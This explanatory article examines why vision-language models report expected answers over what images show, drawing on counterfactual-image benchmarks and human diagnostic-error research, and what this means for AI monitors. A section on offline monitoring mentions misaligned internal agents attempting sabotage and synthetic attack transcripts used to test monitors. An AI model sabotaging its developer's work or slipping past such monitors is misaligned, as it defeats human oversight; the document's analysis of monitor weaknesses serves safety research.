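# AI systems that report what they expect instead of what is there, and what this means for AI monitoring

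## What does it mean for a model to report what it expects?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. If a user gives it a picture of a dog with five legs and asks how many legs the dog has, it will often answer four. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked five leading models to count the legs in pictures like this. They used an image generator to create ordinary animals and add one leg to each, then kept only the pictures in which the extra leg was clearly visible, which left 68 five-legged mammals and 23 three-legged birds. The models counted correctly on the unaltered pictures but almost never on the altered ones.

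Newer models still make the mistake. In *BaseRSI*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model, a picture of a five-legged wolf from the same collection. It answered in all ten runs that the wolf had four legs, and its written reasoning described "a normal walking dog/canine". Four recent commercial models gave the same answer in 18 of their 21 combined runs.

A learned prior is what a model has learned from its training data to expect before it processes the current input. The expected answer is the one that is right for the typical case, such as "four" when the question is how many legs a dog has. A counterfactual image is one edited or generated to contradict a familiar fact, such as a picture of a five-legged dog. *HoloCount* (2026), a test of visual counting, describes another example, a one-clawed lobster. The bias rate is the share of answers on atypical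 inputs that match the expected answer. A model that answers "four" for eight out of ten five-legged dogs has a bias rate of 80 per cent. Grounding is the degree to which an answer depends on the actual input.

Miscounting legs does little harm in itself. But companies now also use AI models as monitors, which read another system's actions, outputs or sensor data and flag what needs attention. A monitor is useful mainly for catching unusual cases.

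### Substitution, fabrication and omission

The answer "four" for the five-legged dog is a substitution, because the model reports the expected number in place of the observed one. A model can also substitute one kind of object for another. In *FlySearch* (2025), a test in which vision-language models search a scene for an object, one model mistook a giraffe walking through city streets for a dog.

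In fabrication, a model makes up content for a missing input. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models questions about images without supplying them. The models commonly described the missing images anyway, down to the characters on a car's licence plate, and expressed no doubt. Asadi and colleagues distinguish such a description, a mirage, from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds a false detail to an image it was given. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes mirages to training that never covers the case of a missing image, so the model answers as if it had filled in the picture from the question.

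The expected answer depends on the question as well as the subject, and it need not be a normal finding. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini-3-Pro for diagnoses from X-rays, heart traces and skin photographs that did not exist, it reported disease more often than healthy findings, and heart attacks and melanomas were among its common answers. Perhaps requests for a diagnosis in the training data usually come with a picture of something wrong.

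In an omission, the model leaves the unusual item out of its answer. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) pasted a yellow star onto chest images and told models to count the pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but it reported the star in nearly every image when asked to describe everything it could see. Shin scores each image under both the narrow task and the open request, giving 1 if the model reports the item and 0 if it doesn't, then subtracts the narrow-task score from the open-request score. The estimate includes only images where the model reports the item under the open request, so a star too faint for the model to pick out cannot count as an omission.

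Omission is less clearly a case of reporting what is expected than the other two forms. An instruction to count ribs narrows the answer regardless of what a model has learned about chest scans. Shin replies that instructions affect people the same way, since those who fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit during a ball game do so because an experimenter told them to count passes. That makes the comparison with people fair, but leaves open how much of the omission comes from a learned prior. Instructions are harder to blame for a case in *FlySearch*, where the task was to find the object that did not belong. In one city scene, every commercial model named a yellow taxi instead of the tank next to it.

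### Random error, flattery and deception

A model that merely counts badly will make errors both above and below the true number. Zhang and colleagues report this pattern in the same model that gave the wolf four legs ten times running. When given a grid with 58 black squares, it produced totals scattered between 52 and 64. Nobody has a fixed idea of how many squares in a grid should be black, so the errors had no expected answer to cluster around.

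Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, requires some hint of what the user wants. Several older tests gave such a hint. They might show a cat smaller than a mouse and ask "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?", so a wrong answer could come from the wording as easily as from the picture. Vo and colleagues asked only "How many legs does this animal have?", and in questions about sports shoes they called the Nike swoosh a stylized curve. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) removed a further hint by replacing the subject's name with a general word, such as "parrot" with "animal". This barely changed accuracy or bias, because the model can still identify the parrot from the picture and give the expected count.

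Deliberate deception needs a goal that the false report serves, and it is hard to think of a goal served by denying that a dog has a fifth leg. Shin describes the omissions in the rib-counting test as the non-strategic counterpart of deception. Qwen3.8-27B's written reasoning about the wolf includes a check for "a fifth or any trick" before settling on four. This is only weak evidence against deception, because a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produced its answer. Stronger evidence is that errors of this kind vary with the clarity of the image and the strength of the prior, as one would expect if the model weighs evidence badly. Without further tests, a reader can't tell which of these failures caused a single false report.

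### When the expected answer is the right one

Relying on a prior is often correct. Bayes' rule, which states how far evidence should shift a belief, makes clear when. In its odds form it is one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The prior odds are the odds that the dog has five legs rather than four, before anyone looks at the photo. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable this photo would be if the dog had five legs than if it had four. The posterior odds are the odds a careful observer should assign after seeing the photo.

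Suppose the prior odds that an animal has five legs rather than four are 1 to 100,000. A blurred photo shows a smear that could be an extra leg, a tail or a shadow, and it favours five by 100 to 1. Multiplying gives odds of 1 to 1,000, so "four" is the right answer even though the photo alone favours five. A clear photo in which five separate legs reach the ground might favour five by 10,000,000 to 1. The odds are then 100 to 1 for five, and "five" is the right answer. A model that answers "four" to both photos is reporting what it expects instead of what is there.

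Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In powers of ten, the blurred photo gives −5 + 2 = −3 and the clear one gives −5 + 7 = 2, where a positive total favors five legs. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) uses this form to study questions on which a text passage and an image support different answers. It multiplies the evidence from each source by a weight and adds the results to the prior. A weight of 1 means that the model counts the evidence at its proper strength. In the dog example, a model that gave the clear photo a weight of 0.5 would arrive at −5 + 3.5 = −1.5, which is odds of about 32 to 1 for four legs. Such a model would detect the evidence in the photo and use it, but give it too little weight.

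Real models respond to evidence in the right direction. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) gave eleven open models images that contradict an expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of the expected parrot. Answers shifted towards the parrot when the image was blurred and towards the eagle when the prior was weaker. Both effects were clear in ten of the eleven models, and they add in log-odds, as in Bayes' rule. Together they explain only 3 to 10 per cent of the variation in which answer won, so they cannot be used to predict a particular reply. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a similar result for colour. In five of six models, the prior influenced answers more as the colour in the image became harder to make out.

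Counterfactual tests can be unfair to a model when the images are blurred. In a collection where every dog has five legs, the odds the model learned from ordinary photographs no longer apply, and nobody has told it so. The tests are fair when the images are clear, because in the worked example the evidence in the clear photo outweighs the ordinary prior odds of 1 to 100,000 without any warning. Cueing, which means telling the model in advance that the input may be unusual, raises the prior odds. If a cue raised them to 1 to 10, even the blurred photo would give odds of 10 to 1 for five legs.

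### Telling expectation from poor eyesight

A model with poor vision in effect receives a blurred photo every time. Its "four" might then be the best answer it can give, and the remedy would be to improve its vision rather than change how it weighs evidence. Researchers therefore need a way to tell whether a model's prior overrode good evidence or the model never received it.

Typical pictures are no help by themselves. On a four-legged dog, counting the legs and recalling the usual number lead to the same answer, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, point out. A perfect score on such pictures is compatible with never having counted anything. (This limits what the check on unaltered pictures by Vo and colleagues can establish. It shows that the models knew the animals and brands in question. It does not show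 that they could count legs.)

The solution is to test models on pairs of images that differ in one respect. Wang and colleagues change an octagonal stop sign into a diamond, leave the rest of the street scene unchanged, and compare accuracy on the typical and atypical versions. They also include abstract figures with no expected answer. If a model gets the abstract figures and the ordinary sign right but calls the diamond an octagon, it can evidently recognise shapes, which suggests that the error comes from its prior expectation that stop signs are octagonal.

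Alzahrani and colleagues also use pairs, and sort every answer on an altered picture as correct, biased (matching the expected count) or another error. People who saw each picture for a few seconds got nearly all of them right, altered or not, so the alterations are not simply hard to see. Errors from weak counting should spread over many numbers, but 77 per cent of the models' errors landed on the expected count. For the animals in Vo and colleagues' study, the figure was 94 per cent.

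This check is harder to interpret when the edit is small. A model that miscounts five legs by one may answer four, which is also the expected answer. Larger edits avoid this problem, and Alzahrani and colleagues include some, such as a giraffe with five heads. A model that miscounts five heads by one will answer four or six. If it answers one, it is almost certainly relying on a learned expectation that giraffes have one head.

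Even when a model's wrong answer plainly comes from its prior, poor vision may be the underlying cause. Zhang and colleagues made two separate changes to their model's weights, one that gives it a finer view of the image and one that makes it count what the image shows instead of giving the number it expects. For the five-legged wolf, the finer view alone produced the right answer in five runs out of five, and the counting change alone in none of three. The result was nearly the opposite for a car badge with five rings, where Audi's has four. The finer view left the answer at four in all five runs, while the counting change corrected two runs of three. So the wolf error, which looks like expectation overriding sight, happened mostly because the model saw the image poorly and fell back on what it expected. These few runs, on questions selected because the unmodified model got them wrong, establish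 that both causes occur but not how common each is.

Another approach is to compare a model's answers to the same question with and without the image, as *Mirage Probes* (2026) does. If the answers agree, the image may have contributed nothing, but it may also have shown the typical case. Vankadaru and DuTell measure a model's prior by removing the image and taking the model's preference between two answers as the strength of its expectation.

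*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence of checks for questions that require both recognising what is in an image and knowing a fact about it. In one example, a model was shown a photograph of a pale tussock moth, which is native to Europe and Asia, and placed it on the East Coast of North America. The researchers then ask the model whether the picture shows a pale tussock moth. If it answers yes, and answers no to three wrong names, it has recognised the insect, so its mistake about where the moth lives arose at a later step. The last check puts the moth's name into the original question to test whether the model can produce the fact when it doesn't have to identify the insect.

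### What AI monitors do

The best-documented monitors work inside AI companies. These companies increasingly use AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, for internal work including safety research and the training of new models. A misaligned agent, one whose aims differ from its developer's, could use its access to do damage. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes the usual arrangement. A separate model reads transcripts of the agents' actions and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then examine the flagged activity and decide how to respond. This monitoring is called "offline" because it happens after the agent has acted, so it cannot stop the action. As far as GovAI could establish, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published information about such monitoring. Both test their monitors on synthetic attacks,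 transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might attempt.

A verifier is a related kind of model that judges whether an agent completed its task. A monitor can miss an anomaly, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging an ordinary case. How often each error occurs depends partly on the base rate, which is how common anomalies are among the cases the monitor checks. The base rate corresponds to the rarity of five-legged dogs in the worked example. If nearly every transcript records ordinary work, the prior odds that any one contains sabotage are very low, so a monitor that weighs evidence correctly needs a lot of evidence before flagging a transcript.

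## What does research on human diagnostic error show about expectation?

In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) studied expectation errors by showing playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. They used a tachistoscope, a device that displays a picture for a brief, precisely timed period. Some cards were normal, while others had the suit painted the wrong colour, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. Each student saw five cards, of which one to four were altered. Each card appeared first for 10 milliseconds and then for increasingly longer periods, up to one second. After each exposure, the student reported everything they had seen. A card counted as recognised once the student had named it correctly twice in a row.

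On average, students needed to see a normal playing card for 28 milliseconds to recognise it, and an altered one for 114. They recognised every normal card within 350 milliseconds, but still failed to recognise about one in ten altered cards after a second. Before recognising an altered card, they mostly mistook it for a normal one, often with confidence, and all but one of the students did this at least once. When shown a red six of spades, some went by the shape and reported an ordinary six of spades, while others went by the colour and reported the six of hearts. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row.

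In other reports, students mixed what was on the card with what they expected. Half described red spades or clubs as purple, brown, "black in red light" or something similar. Only 15 per cent gave such answers for the normal red cards, which the experimenters had coloured with the same slightly muddy paint. Six students complained that the symbols pointed the wrong way while still naming the wrong suit, so they had apparently noticed some of the evidence before it changed their answer.

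Experience with altered cards helped a great deal. A student whose very first card was altered needed 360 milliseconds to recognise it. After one altered card the next took 230, and after two or three it took 84. Seeing normal cards first did not help, so practice with the device cannot explain most of the drop. (The overall average of 114 cannot be a plain mean of these figures, since at most half of the altered cards came after two or more others. The direction of the change is therefore better established than its size.)

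Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist perceiving the unexpected, but that interpretation is open to dispute. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication, by Horner and Tung in 2011, records its result as mixed, and quotes their view that the findings do not fit the idea of resistance. Bayes' rule offers a simpler explanation for the delay. An observer who considers a red spade very unlikely needs more evidence to report one, and a longer exposure provides it.

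### Expectation errors in radiology

Radiologists' images stay on file, so colleagues can later find what someone missed. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, puts the everyday error rate at 3 to 5 per cent of the imaging studies that radiologists report. Several of the errors that radiologists have catalogued involve an expectation that forms too early or lasts too long.

Anchoring means holding on to a first impression when later information conflicts with it. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* (Onder, Yarasir and colleagues, 2021) describes a ten-year-old girl whose left lung had collapsed after a road accident. The on-call radiologist diagnosed a torn airway. A clinician then telephoned to say that inserting the girl's breathing tube had been difficult, and asked whether a blocked airway could explain the scan. The radiologist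 rejected the idea at once and searched the literature for exceptional cases that supported a tear. By the second day the lung had largely reinflated, which made a tear unlikely. Searching for supporting cases is an example of confirmation bias, which often accompanies anchoring.

In premature closure, the radiologist accepts a diagnosis before considering the alternatives. Onder and colleagues describe a man with advanced stomach cancer who came to hospital with abdominal pain. His scan showed a thickened abdominal lining, which the radiologist took for spreading cancer. The scan also showed that his feeding tube had slipped into the abdominal cavity, where the liquid food was causing an infection. He recovered from the infection after doctors removed the tube and treated him.

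Satisfaction of search is the tendency to stop looking after finding one abnormality. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast, where a mammogram showed a tumour. A later scan revealed a second cancer in her left breast. When radiologists went back to the mammogram, they found a sign of the second cancer that had been missed in the first reading.

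Satisfaction of report is the uncritical repetition of an earlier reader's conclusion. Onder and colleagues describe a man whose follow-up scans after throat cancer also showed the tops of his lungs. Report after report mentioned harmless scarring there, and readers who relied on those reports repeatedly missed a nodule growing inside the scar. The nodule proved to be a new lung cancer. Radiologists can also rely too much on software, which is called automation bias. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an invented case in which an AI tool marks nothing on a mammogram and the radiologist signs it off without a close look, missing a small tumour.

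It is hard to establish how much radiological error is due to these causes. Brady reproduces a classification of 1,269 errors discussed at case conferences in a US Army hospital over eight years. Satisfaction of search accounts for 22 per cent of them and satisfaction of report for 6 per cent. The largest category, at 42 per cent, covers visible abnormalities that nobody reported, without specifying why.

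Reviewers also know how each case ended, and that knowledge changes what they see. Brady cites a 1993 study in which radiologists reread the earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with breast cancer. They found signs of cancer in 41 per cent of cases when reading blind and in 75 per cent when they knew the later findings. Some missed findings that look obvious in a case report were probably not obvious to someone who had no reason to expect them.

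### The gorilla in the lung scan

Experiments avoid the problem of hindsight, because the researcher decides beforehand what is in the image. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to do a familiar task, searching lung scans for nodules, which are small growths that can be cancerous. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, into the last case, and 83 per cent of the radiologists did not see it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked directly at its location, so their failure was in interpreting that part of the image.

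This is called inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something fully visible while attending to another task. A radiologist searching for nodules arguably should ignore a gorilla, but Onder and colleagues report a similar failure to see something the radiologist was supposed to find. A woman had fallen down stairs, and the radiologist on call read her hip scans as normal. She had a fracture in which the bone had been driven together, so it appeared as a bright line. The radiologist later explained that he had not expected a fracture to look like that, since fractures usually appear as dark lines. His own account of why he missed it is weak evidence, but it fits the experiments.

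Expertise seems to offer little protection against missing the unexpected. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, pooled 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found that 56 per cent of experts missed the unexpected item, against 62 per cent of novices, a difference small enough to be chance. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. Robson and Tangen think this is probably a sign of skill, because experts have learned to filter out details that don't matter when comparing fingerprints.

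### When the target is rare

Nobody was told to look for the gorilla, but people also miss things they are searching for if those things seldom appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by asking people to search for a target that was present in 50, 10 or 1 per cent of displays. People missed 7, 16 and 30 per cent of the targets respectively, according to the summary in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

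Searchers miss even rarer targets more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

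Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months. Fourteen breast radiologists took part, and cancer remained rare, at about 1 per cent of cases. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers, so those seven were visible.

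The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on the result. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less careful, which would have reduced the difference the study found. It may equally have made them more willing to call a doubtful case cancer, since a false alarm would not harm a patient.

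Controlled experiments suggest that people demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People became much less willing to report rare targets, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. Smaller studies found larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than the pooled figure.

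One leading account of the effect involves two thresholds. One is how much evidence a person needs before calling an item a target, and the other is how long the person searches before giving up. Under Bayes' rule, a person should require more evidence when targets are rare. But a person who gives up early never sees the evidence that could have overturned the prior.

Whether the shift is a mistake also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Among 1,000 women, ten of whom have cancer, radiologists would miss three cancers and raise 198 false alarms at the error rates Evans and colleagues measured in the clinic. At the laboratory rates, they would miss about one cancer and raise 267 false alarms. The difference in false alarms could be chance, and the researchers chose the cases by hand, so the numbers only illustrate the trade-off. Evans and colleagues suggest that the kind of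 caution that makes sense for reports of flying saucers may serve people badly in cancer screening.

### Attempts to correct the error

Radiology articles offer plenty of advice on bias, most of it meant to keep radiologists from forming an expectation too early. Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues (2024), in *Let us talk about mistakes*, tell radiologists to interpret the images before reading earlier reports, the referring doctor's suspected diagnosis or the output of detection software. Chotai and colleagues recommend surveying the whole image before concentrating on the first finding, then deliberately searching again. The advice is sensible, but neither article tests whether teaching it to clinicians reduces their errors.

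Researchers have tested remedies for the low-prevalence effect, mostly on students in laboratories, and many failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists the attempts. Showing people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at did not make them search more thoroughly. Neither forcing them to wait before answering nor showing them half the display at a time removed the effect. Filming them improved detection overall but did not change the gap in detection between rare and common targets. Experiments in which two people searched the same display gave conflicting results.

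Changing the question did eliminate the effect. When Taylor and colleagues asked which item most resembled a target, instead of whether a target was present, people often picked out the real target. In practice, people answering this question would flag an item in every display, including the great majority with no target. Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target. The effect returned at that step, where people who could locate the best candidate still hesitated to call it a target when targets were rare.

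Making targets less rare has worked best. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven methods Wolfe and colleagues tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and that these also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues improved detection without the additional false alarms by scattering 50 "probe" displays with known targets among 250 ordinary ones. Airports similarly project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage, though mainly to train and assess staff.

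However, when students searched for both a T and an O, probes helped most with the letter that appeared in them more often. Eye tracking indicated that students looked more at shapes like the probes but did not inspect more of the display. This limits the method to anomalies that someone has anticipated.

Feedback can strengthen or reverse the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people were told after every display whether they had been right, probably because they were nearly always told that nothing had been there. They also describe a mammography experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which exaggerated feedback about misses reversed the effect and made people too ready to report cancer.

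Removing expectation entirely might not be desirable, because it is also part of what makes experts good. Trainees work slowly through checklists and come to rely on fast, intuitive judgement as they gain experience, according to Sorantin and colleagues, who consider that judgement more prone to bias. But a radiologist without it would read far fewer scans. Prior information can also improve accuracy. In a 1997 study that Brady cites, five experienced radiologists were right 77 per cent of the time when they read X-rays without clinical information and 80 per cent when they read them with it five months later, a modest gain.

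In the playing card experiment, students may have named normal cards in 28 milliseconds partly because they knew what cards look like. The experiment included no cards without an expected colour, so we can't tell how much of that speed came from expectation.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A student who calls a red six of spades the six of hearts makes the same kind of error as a model that says a five-legged dog has four legs. Both substitute what they expect for what is there. Seeing the cards for longer corrected most of the students' errors, and sharper images similarly moved the models tested by Vankadaru and DuTell away from the expected answer.

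People and models make these errors in very different circumstances. Bruner and Postman's students saw each card for only a fraction of a second. Given a few seconds with an altered picture, people count almost perfectly, while models often fail on the same pictures. Radiologists do miss visible abnormalities without any such time limit, but they are searching a large image for something that may be faint, may be anywhere and is usually absent. A question about how many legs a dog has names the feature to check, and the dog fills much of the picture. The human studies include few examples of people failing at so easy a task. The closest example is the one altered card in ten that students still had not recognised after a full second.

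Similar errors can have different causes. The same model needed different fixes for its errors on the five-legged wolf and the five-ringed car badge, so a similarity between a model's error and a radiologist's is only weak evidence that they have the same cause.

People's expectations also change quickly with what they have just seen. Two or three altered cards were enough to make the next one much easier to recognize, and the low-prevalence effect depends on how often targets appear in the current task. A model normally keeps the same weights from one case to the next, so neither a long run of normal cases nor a few abnormal ones will change how likely it is to detect the next abnormality unless those cases are part of its input. Probes work on people by making a rare target seem common, so there is no reason to expect them to help a model that processes each case separately.

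## How often do models give the expected answer when an image contradicts it?

Before anyone tested models on pictures of dogs with extra legs, Bitton-Guetta and colleagues released WHOOPS! (2023), a set of synthetic pictures that defy common sense. HallusionBench (Guan and colleagues, 2024) and VLind-Bench (Lee and colleagues, 2025) followed, and both relied mainly on yes-or-no questions. Vo and colleagues object that the wording of older tests, including these two, can hint at the wrong answer. Models also tend to answer yes, which is why Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions. The best published scores, 31 per cent for GPT-4V on HallusionBench and 89 per cent for GPT-4o on VLind-Bench, are therefore a poor guide to how often models give the expected answer when an image contradicts it.

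### Seven subjects and neutral questions

Vo and colleagues designed their test set, VLMBias, to avoid these problems. It covers six subjects besides animals, and most of its pictures contain one small change that makes the familiar answer wrong. The researchers showed each of the 464 pictures at three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images, and asked each counting question in two neutral wordings.

All five models passed an initial check on 66 unaltered pictures without an error. On the test images, average accuracy was 17.05 per cent, and 75.70 per cent of answers matched the expected one. Results varied a good deal by subject:

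| Subject | Change | Correct (%) | Expected answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2 | 94 |
| Car and shoe logos | A different number of points, rings, stripes or curves | 6 | 93 |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9 | 89 |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26 | 68 |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2 | 93 |
| Optical illusions | True answer reversed in half the pictures | 51 | 49 |
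| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22 | 43 |

The row for optical illusions distorts the averages because half of those pictures are the classic versions, for which the well-known answer is right. On the altered half, the models were right only 24 per cent of the time. If the averages left out the classic versions, overall accuracy would fall to 13 per cent and the share of expected answers would rise to about 80 per cent. One model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did better on the altered illusions (66 per cent) than on the classic ones (43 per cent). It had passed the initial check, but the check for illusions required only the name of the illusion and its textbook answer, which a model could give from memory.

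The models also tended to repeat their errors. Vo and colleagues put every question to two of the models five times, and on average a model's most common answer made up 93 per cent of its replies. For only 27 per cent of the questions was at least one of the five replies right. When asked how confident they were, the models answered 91 per cent on average. Repeating the question or asking a model how sure it is would therefore not have exposed most of these mistakes.

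Results were only a little different for two models released later in 2025. GPT-5 scored 31 per cent overall, mainly because it counted chess pieces correctly 85 per cent of the time, but it got only 5 per cent of the animals right. Grok-4 scored 18 per cent overall.

### When the expectation comes from the picture itself

For most of these subjects, the expectation comes from training. The patterned grids are an exception, because Vo and colleagues invented the pattern and no model can have memorised it. Each grid has between 6 and 12 cells on a side, and each cell holds circles or tally marks. Cells on the border hold one mark, cells in the next ring hold two, and the number keeps rising towards the centre. One cell in each grid breaks this rule. In a seven-by-seven grid, for example, cell C3 would normally hold three circles, but the altered picture might show two. The model has to report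 how many circles are in C3.

Of the tasks in VLMBias, this one is most like spotting one odd entry in a log, where the neighbouring entries create the expectation and only the entry itself contradicts it. The models were right 22 per cent of the time, and 43 per cent of their answers were the number the pattern predicts.

It is hard to tell how many of those answers came from expectation. About a third of the answers were neither right nor predicted by the pattern, compared with at most 6 per cent on any other subject, so the models often misread the grid. Misreading can also produce the predicted number by accident, because two of the four cells next to C3 are in the same ring and hold three circles. A model that reads the cell to the right of C3, or the one below it, will answer "three" without having expected anything. The check on unaltered pictures left out the grids, so there is no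 figure for how often the models read an ordinary cell correctly.

The task is easier than monitoring in one respect, because the question specifies which cell to look at, whereas a monitor has to find the odd entry itself.

### Matched pairs and small counts

VLMBias compares a large set of altered pictures with a small set of ordinary ones. Alzahrani and colleagues built CounterCount so that every altered picture is paired with its ordinary version. They generated a realistic picture of a familiar subject, then had the same image generator change only the number of one part. They inspected each pair by hand and regenerated the ones that failed. CounterCount contains 554 pairs covering 379 subjects, from geckos to the Japanese flag. Most of the counts are small, because models count less accurately as numbers grow. A typical question is "How many legs does this parrot have?", followed by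 four options: the true count, the usual count and two other numbers.

The researchers tested 16 models with their reasoning modes switched off. On average, the models chose the right number for 91.6 per cent of the ordinary pictures and 49.5 per cent of the altered ones, and every model did worse on the altered pictures. They chose the usual count for 39.1 per cent of the altered pictures and one of the other two wrong numbers for 11.4 per cent. Offering the usual count as an option did not cause the problem. When the models had to supply the number themselves, they were right for 46.8 per cent of the altered pictures and gave the usual count for 39.3 per cent.

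The two commercial models in the test, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, date from June and July 2026. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of any model on ordinary pictures, 96.9 per cent, but was below average on altered ones, at 47.5 per cent. Someone choosing a model by its score on ordinary pictures would therefore have picked one of the weaker performers on altered ones. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, beat both commercial models on altered pictures, with 64.6 and 62.1 per cent.

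VLMBias and CounterCount differ in the models tested, the subjects and the size of the edits, so the difference between 17 per cent on the first and 49.5 per cent on the second is not evidence of progress. Qwen3.8-27B, the second-best of the models just named, is also the one that reported four legs on the five-legged wolf in all ten attempts.

The models found some subjects much harder than others. For spiders, insects and other crawling creatures, they were right about 20 per cent of the time and gave the usual count 73 per cent of the time. For houses and other residential buildings, they were right 82 per cent of the time and gave the usual count in 9 per cent of cases. The strength of the expectation probably explains part of the difference, because a spider with four legs contradicts a textbook fact, while a cottage with three chimneys is just uncommon. But legs are also harder to count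 than chimneys because they are thinner and more numerous.

On altered pictures, accuracy fell from 69 per cent when the right answer was two to 20 per cent when it was seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not decline this way. If the models were counting in both cases, accuracy should have fallen with larger numbers in both. They were more likely recalling the number on the ordinary pictures, where recall is enough to answer correctly.

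### Missing parts and extra parts

Models overlooked missing parts far more often than extra ones. When Alzahrani and colleagues removed parts, such as one of a cat's legs, 64 to 67 per cent of answers gave the usual count, depending on how many parts were missing. When they added parts, 22 to 36 per cent did. They suggest that an absence is easier to overlook and that the model fills in the missing part from prior knowledge.

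At least for legs, this difference must come from the evidence rather than the prior. Three-legged dogs are much more common than five-legged ones, so the prior alone should make a model more likely to report a missing leg than an extra one. However, a photo of an ordinary dog almost never shows five legs, but it may well show three, because one leg can be hidden behind another. Suppose that one in ten photos of ordinary dogs shows only three legs. Seeing three legs then multiplies the odds that the dog is missing a leg by at most 10. If the prior odds were 1 to 1,000, they would rise only to 1 to 100, and "four" would still be the better answer.

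That would excuse a model only if the missing leg could be out of view. The researchers made sure that the edited area was fully visible in every picture, which should rule this out. But a model trained on millions of ordinary photographs may treat a gap as a hidden leg. The wording may also encourage this, since the question is about how many legs the cat has, not how many the picture shows. A model could count three visible legs, assume a fourth is hidden and answer "four".

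The patterned grids provide weak evidence of the same difference. Vo and colleagues report 17 per cent accuracy when they removed a mark and 28 per cent when they added one or replaced a circle with another shape. Marks in a grid don't hide one another as legs can, so if this difference is real, something besides hidden parts must contribute to it.

### When the question mentions the usual fact

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) extends the test beyond counting. Its benchmark, PriVE-Bench, appeared in July 2026 and contains 1,469 altered images in five areas: objects with a part missing, counts, logos on fashion items, everyday objects with an unusual feature, and brain scans. The paper measures a "prior-following error rate", which is the same as the bias rate.

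GPT-5 was right on 78 per cent of the original images and 47 per cent of the altered ones. It gave the expected answer on 51 per cent of the altered images, and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost the same results on them. Six open models did worse, getting 28 to 40 per cent of the altered images right and giving the expected answer on 54 to 69 per cent. Counting was again the hardest area, where the eight models were right on average 17 per cent of the time and gave the expected answer 78 per cent of the time.

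These rates probably overstate how often models would make the error if asked a neutral question. In the main tests, the prompt reminds the model of the usual fact before asking about the picture. Sun and colleagues did this deliberately, to see whether a model would still answer from the image under pressure. But as with the older tests, the main results don't show whether a model trusted its own expectation or went along with the prompt.

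Even with the reminder, the error was much more common on some tasks than on others. GPT-5 did better on altered everyday objects (85 per cent) than on unaltered ones (73 per cent). For objects with a part missing, the models gave the expected answer 43 per cent of the time, much less often than for counting. In CounterCount, by contrast, models gave the expected answer most often when parts were missing. Perhaps a question about a particular part directs the model to the gap, while a request for a total does not.

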